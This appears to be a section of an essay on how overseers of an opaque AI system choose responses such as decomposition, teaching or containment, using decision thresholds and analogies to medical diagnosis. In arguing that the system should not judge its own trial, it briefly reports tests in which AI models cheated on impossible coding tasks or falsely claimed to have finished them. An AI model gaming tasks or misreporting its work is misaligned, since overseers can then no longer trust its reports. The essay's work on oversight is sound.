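The figures are rough, so the managers should check how much their choice depends on them. The first three responses are within 2.5 units of each other, and raising one guess from 80 to 90 would put research ahead of teaching. Light containment is 12 units ahead of all three, so only a much larger mistake would change that choice. If the other two sources stay in the ratio three to two, light containment remains the best choice as long as the probability of complexity is between about 18% and 82%, so the inspectors don't need to argue about whether it is 45% or 55%.

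### How much a better diagnosis is worth

If the managers could find out the source for certain before choosing, they would pick the response with the smallest loss in each column. Their expected loss would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 13.5.

The value of information is the expected loss that it avoids. A perfect diagnosis would reduce the expected loss to 13.5 units. Without light containment, the managers' lowest expected loss is otherwise 40.5 units, so the diagnosis would be worth 27 units, or £270,000. With light containment, the lowest expected loss is 28.5 units, so the diagnosis would be worth 15 units. No real test is perfect, so these are upper limits on what the managers should pay for any investigation whose only purpose is to choose between these responses.

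A diagnosis is less valuable when one response works tolerably well whatever the source of the opacity, because the overseer loses less by being wrong about the source. An overseer who is about to commission an expensive diagnosis should first spend a day looking for such a response.

### Trying a response to see what happens

The managers can also learn about the source by trying a response on a small scale. Suppose inspectors split up the system's decisions on 50 past ships. They agree beforehand to count the trial as a success if their combined verdicts match what inspections found for at least 45 ships. They estimate that the probability of success is 0.9 if the source is complexity, 0.2 if it is an alien concept, and 0.1 if the explanation is missing.

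The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53. After a success, the probability of complexity is 0.45/0.53, or 85%. The same calculation gives the other probabilities, and the managers can then work out the expected losses again:

| | Before the trial | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of complexity | 50% | 85% | 11% |
| Probability of an alien concept | 30% | 11% | 51% |
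| Probability of a missing explanation | 20% | 4% | 38% |
| Expected loss: decompose | 43 | **19.1** | 70.0 |
| Expected loss: teach or translate | 40.5 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Expected loss: research with full containment | 41 | 47.7 | **33.4** |
| Expected loss: decompose under light containment | **28.5** | 20.9 | 37.0 |

After a success, plain decomposition is slightly better than light containment. After a failure, an alien concept is the most likely source, but the managers should still choose research with full containment over teaching. Teaching would lead to a loss of 80 if the explanation turned out to be missing, and the chance of that is now 38%.

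The trial reduces the expected loss from 28.5 to 0.53 × 19.1 + 0.47 × 33.4 = 25.8, so it is worth up to 2.7 units, or £27,000. If it would cost more than that in inspectors' time, the managers should skip it and use light containment. If light containment weren't available, the trial would be worth 14.7 units.

Someone other than the system should decide whether the trial has succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

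#### What doctors have learned from treating first

Doctors often use a treatment to test a diagnosis. In *Diagnosis using “test of treatment”* (2009), Glasziou, Rose and colleagues recommend this when one diagnosis is very likely but not certain, the treatment works for most people who have the condition, and the result can soon be measured. They warn that a patient may get better for other reasons, and that the right treatment may fail because the dose was too small or the course too short.

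Some of these tests are weak. For example, doctors may test for acid reflux by giving the patient an acid-suppressing drug. In five randomised trials, 78% of people with reflux responded to such drugs, but so did 46% of people without it. If a patient has a 50% chance of having reflux, responding to the drug raises that chance only to 63%.

A trial would be too weak to help the port choose if decomposition succeeded 78% of the time under complexity and 46% of the time otherwise, because light containment would have the lowest expected loss after either result. Before running any trial, an overseer should work out what they would do after each outcome, since the trial won't help them choose if they would do the same thing regardless.

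People can badly misjudge a test of this kind, as the diagnosis of tuberculosis shows. For decades, doctors have given ordinary antibiotics to people with a long-lasting cough and taken improvement as a sign that they don't have tuberculosis. *Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults* pooled eight studies and found that the test correctly identified 67% of people with tuberculosis and 73% of people without it, figures below the recommended minimum.

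Divala, Corbett and colleagues (2023), in *Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis in symptomatic adults in Malawi (ACT-TB study)*, then ran a randomised trial with 1,583 adults. Of those without tuberculosis, 89% felt better after a week on antibiotics, but so did 79% of those given none, so most people would have improved anyway. In the group given azithromycin, 25 of the 28 people with tuberculosis (also 89%) said they had improved. The number is small, but doctors could learn practically nothing about whether a patient in that group had tuberculosis from whether they improved.

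The port needs a comparison group for the same reason. Inspectors who spend two weeks studying past ships may get better at judging them even without decomposition, so half of the inspectors, chosen at random, should study the same ships for the same time without using it.

Glasziou and colleagues also suggest stopping and restarting a treatment to see whether the benefit comes and goes with it. The port can do this with decomposition by taking away the worksheets that divide up the decisions, but not with teaching, because people can't forget a concept at will.

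### The treatment threshold

Often the choice is simpler, such as whether to impose a limit or not. Pauker and Kassirer published a rule for choices like this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Suppose a treatment has a net benefit *B* for a patient who has the disease and does net harm *H* to one who doesn't. If *p* is the probability of disease, treating is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

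*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

An overseer deciding whether to limit a system that may be dangerous is like a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The overseer should impose the limit if the probability of danger exceeds the harm of a needless limit divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a needed limit. If a needless limit does 1 unit of harm and a needed one prevents 9, the threshold is 10%.

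The port can use this to choose between plain decomposition and decomposition under light containment. If the source is complexity, containment is needless and wastes 18 − 10 = 8. It saves 25 if the source is an alien concept and 55 if the explanation is missing, which averages 37 when weighted by the original probabilities of those two sources. Containment is therefore worthwhile when the chance that the source isn't complexity is above 8/(8 + 37), or about 18%. Before the trial, that chance is 50%, so the port should use containment. After a successful trial, the chance falls to 15% and the threshold rises to about 20%, because the mix of the other two sources has changed. The managers can then drop the containment.

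Pauker and Kassirer also worked out when to test first. If the probability of disease is below one threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above a second, higher threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two. This pattern holds when the only choices are treating and not treating, but adding a compromise option can change it. At the port, the trial is worth about 4.7 units if the probability of complexity is 20% or 80%, but only 2.7 if it is 50%. At 50%, light containment is so much better than the other responses that new evidence is less likely to show that switching would be a large improvement.

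#### Mistakes in setting the threshold

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the easy mistake of counting the same risk twice. Suppose an accident at the port would cost £1 million, and light containment prevents 80% of accidents but costs £10,000 whether or not it was needed. Its net benefit when an accident would otherwise happen is £790,000, so the threshold probability of an accident for using it is 10,000/800,000, or 1.25%. If the managers think the probability is 2%, they should impose the containment.

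Suppose someone enters the cost of an accident as 2% of £1 million, or £20,000, because an accident is unlikely. The threshold then rises to 10,000/16,000, or 62.5%, which makes the containment look absurd. The error is counting the 2% twice, in both the probability and the loss.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the threshold depends on whose values the decision-maker uses. If the managers give delays to shipping companies twice the weight, the threshold doubles to 2.5%, and the same 2% risk no longer justifies containment. People who live beside the harbour might instead give more weight to the harm that containment would prevent. The managers should therefore write down whose losses they have counted.

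### When nobody can undo the harm

Suppose the accident could instead poison the estuary permanently, and the managers put the loss at £1 billion. The threshold then falls to about one in 80,000. Even 3,000 trials without a failure leave open a failure rate of one in a thousand, so ordinary testing can't show that the risk is below the threshold. In practice, the rule requires containment until the port has a mechanical check, a reliable fallback, or an explanation good enough to exclude the accident.

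Expected loss also leaves out the value of being able to reverse a decision, unless the overseer adds it. If the managers contain the system needlessly, they can lift the limits next month, but if they lift the limits now and the estuary is poisoned, next month's evidence will come too late to prevent the harm. When two responses have similar expected losses, this is a good reason to choose the reversible one.

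Bowkis and colleagues think this problem is especially serious for the safety of very capable AI. Science usually recovers from bad judgements because someone eventually runs a better experiment. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but physicists gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If developers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe, however, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake, so an overseer can't treat release as another experiment.

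### When the probabilities are guesses

The inspectors' 50%, 30% and 20% may be little more than guesses, but they can check whether people who disagree about these figures would still choose the same response. Suppose one inspector would say 70%, 20% and 10%, and another 30%, 40% and 30%. Light containment has an expected loss of 24.1 with the first set of figures and 32.9 with the second. It is the best response in both cases, so the two inspectors can choose it without resolving their disagreement.

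How caution affects an overseer's choice of response depends on what the overseer is unsure about. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, study doctors who dislike not knowing the true odds. When the doubt is about the diagnosis, such doctors test and treat at a lower probability of disease, because treatment limits how bad the outcome can be. When the doubt is about whether the treatment works, they are more reluctant to treat. By the same reasoning, a cautious overseer has more reason to use a well-tested fallback when unsure of the diagnosis, and less reason to rely on a new verbaliser when unsure whether it works. People disagree about whether this kind of caution is rational or a bias.

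#### Choosing without probabilities

Some overseers can't give credible probabilities. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) describes two rules for choosing without them. Before using either, the overseer should discard any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse.

Under the worst-case rule, which economists call maximin, the overseer compares the worst result of each remaining option and picks the least bad. Under the other rule, minimax regret, the overseer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a given source of opacity is its loss minus the smallest loss possible under that source.

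| Response | Worst loss | Regret if complexity | Regret if alien concept | Regret if missing explanation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose | 100 | 0 | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| Teach or translate | 80 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Research with full containment | 50 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| Decompose under light containment | 45 | 8 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

The managers would choose light containment under either rule, as they did with expected loss, so they have little reason to argue about which of the three methods is correct.

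The worst-case rule and minimax regret can also disagree. Suppose light containment isn't available, and full containment would lose 25 units more than the managers thought, so that research would lose 75, 65 or 45. The worst-case rule still picks research, which loses at most 75, compared with 80 for teaching. Minimax regret picks teaching, which never loses more than 35 units more than necessary, whereas research would lose 65 more than necessary if the source is complexity. Minimax regret seems more sensible here, because research loses 35 units less than teaching if the explanation is missing, but 35 more if the source is complexity and 50 more if it is an alien concept. The worst-case rule makes more sense when the port couldn't survive the worst case.

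Neither rule uses probabilities, so adding a far-fetched possibility to the list can change the result. An overseer who knows that a source is very unlikely should use that knowledge, even if they can't give its exact probability.

#### Using several responses at once

Manski proposes another approach, adaptive diversification, for policies that apply in many places. The government randomly assigns different policies to different places, then shifts towards whatever works. This limits the damage from a bad choice while producing evidence.

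Suppose the port has four similar terminals and light containment isn't available. If it funds research with full containment everywhere, its largest regret is 40. If it instead uses plain decomposition at one terminal and research with full containment at the other three, the loss will be 40 if the source is complexity or a missing explanation and 45 if it is an alien concept, and the largest regret falls to 30. This assumes that a mistake at one terminal doesn't affect the others. A port shouldn't rely on that if one damaged ship could block its only harbour entrance.

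### Which response to try first

If the overseer has contained the system and nothing dangerous can happen during the search for the cause, a wrong response mostly wastes time. The problem then resembles repairing a machine. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) gives a simple rule for this, which is to divide the probability that each part is faulty by the cost of checking it and start with the part that has the highest result.

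Suppose a proper attempt at decomposition takes the port six weeks, teaching takes two, and research takes twenty. Dividing each response's chance of being the right one by the weeks it takes gives 0.5/6 = 0.083 for decomposition, 0.3/2 = 0.15 for teaching, and 0.2/20 = 0.01 for research. The port should try teaching first because it is so quick, even though complexity is the more likely diagnosis. It will then need 2 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.2 weeks on average, compared with 11 if it starts with decomposition and about 25 if it starts with research.

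It may be better still to run a diagnostic test before trying any response. When a computer can't print over a network, a technician may have it print to a local printer to find out which half of the system to search. Similarly, the port could run its system on ships with only five recorded details instead of 400. If the inspectors can follow those decisions, the source of the opacity is probably complexity.

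Suppose this takes a week and shows for certain whether the source is complexity. The port then needs 1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 weeks on average, where the 10 weeks are two weeks of teaching plus a 40% chance of twenty weeks of research. That saves more than a week. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) describes a one-step rule for this choice, in which the decision-maker compares going straight to repairs with making exactly one observation first, does whichever is better, and then compares again. The rule is easy to use, but it can miss two observations that are useful only together.

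The ordering rule is the best possible only if the machine has exactly one fault, the right repair always works, everyone can see when it has worked, and no attempt changes the cost of another. AI systems often meet none of these conditions.

### When there is more than one source

Mann and colleagues note that several sources of opacity can affect the same system, and leave the question of how they interact to future work. Doctors have a similar problem. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* contrasts Occam's razor, the preference for one diagnosis that explains everything, with Hickam's dictum that "patients can have as many diseases as they damn well please". *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, a study of physicians who watched video cases, found that combinations of less related diseases were harder to detect. Complexity and an alien concept are largely unrelated sources of opacity, so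 an overseer who has found one could easily overlook the other.

A trial can be misleading when a system is opaque for more than one reason. Suppose that two-fifths of the cases the port's inspectors would call complexity also involve an alien concept, and that decomposition succeeds in only 20% of those mixed cases. If the trial fails, the inspectors' original calculation gives an 11% chance that complexity is involved, but the correct figure is 31%. They would be too quick to abandon decomposition, when they may need to add something to it.

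The port could find out by testing the responses together as well as separately. It could divide its inspectors at random into four groups: one gets no help, one gets the decisions split into parts, one learns the suspected concept, and one gets both. Suppose the groups judge 50%, 52%, 53% and 80% of ships correctly, respectively. Someone who tried only one response at a time would have dropped both as useless. Something similar happened in Popowski and colleagues' study of ranked political posts.

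When a system seems likely to be opaque for more than one reason, it usually makes sense to start with decomposition, even if the ordering rule favours something else. If the inspectors can judge 390 of a ship's 400 details but not the other ten, they know where to look for the alien concept, and teaching it takes much less work. They should keep the split in place while they teach, because removing it would bring back the first barrier. A missing explanation is harder to handle in a mixture, since nobody knows which part of the system it concerns. The managers should keep containment in place around any part whose behaviour nobody can yet predict.

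The loss table should also have a column for each plausible mixture of sources, because a response that does well against either source alone may do badly when both are present.

### When to diagnose again

People are slow to give up a diagnosis once they have acted on it. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* lists anchoring (sticking too closely to a first impression) and confirmation bias among the habits that make doctors too certain. An overseer can guard against both by writing down, before the response starts, the probability of each diagnosis, the expected result, and a date for comparing it with the actual result.

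The overseer should reconsider the diagnosis before that date if:

- **The response fails when it should have worked.** The inspectors should first check that they gave it a fair trial, with enough time and cases. If they did, they should update the probabilities instead of trying the same thing harder.
- **The response works and then stops working.** The first success may have been luck, or the ships arriving at the port may have changed.
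- **A control does as well as the response.** If inspectors who had no help improve just as much, the success was never evidence for the diagnosis.
- **The system, its use or its overseers change.**
- **Nothing on the list fits.** If decomposition, teaching and research have all failed, someone may be withholding information, or the records may be wrong.

A new diagnosis takes time too, so it is worth doing only if it might change the response. If a surprise at the port lowers the probability of complexity from 50% to 40%, light containment is still the best choice. A surprise that might lower it below 18% justifies a new diagnosis, because research with full containment would then be better.
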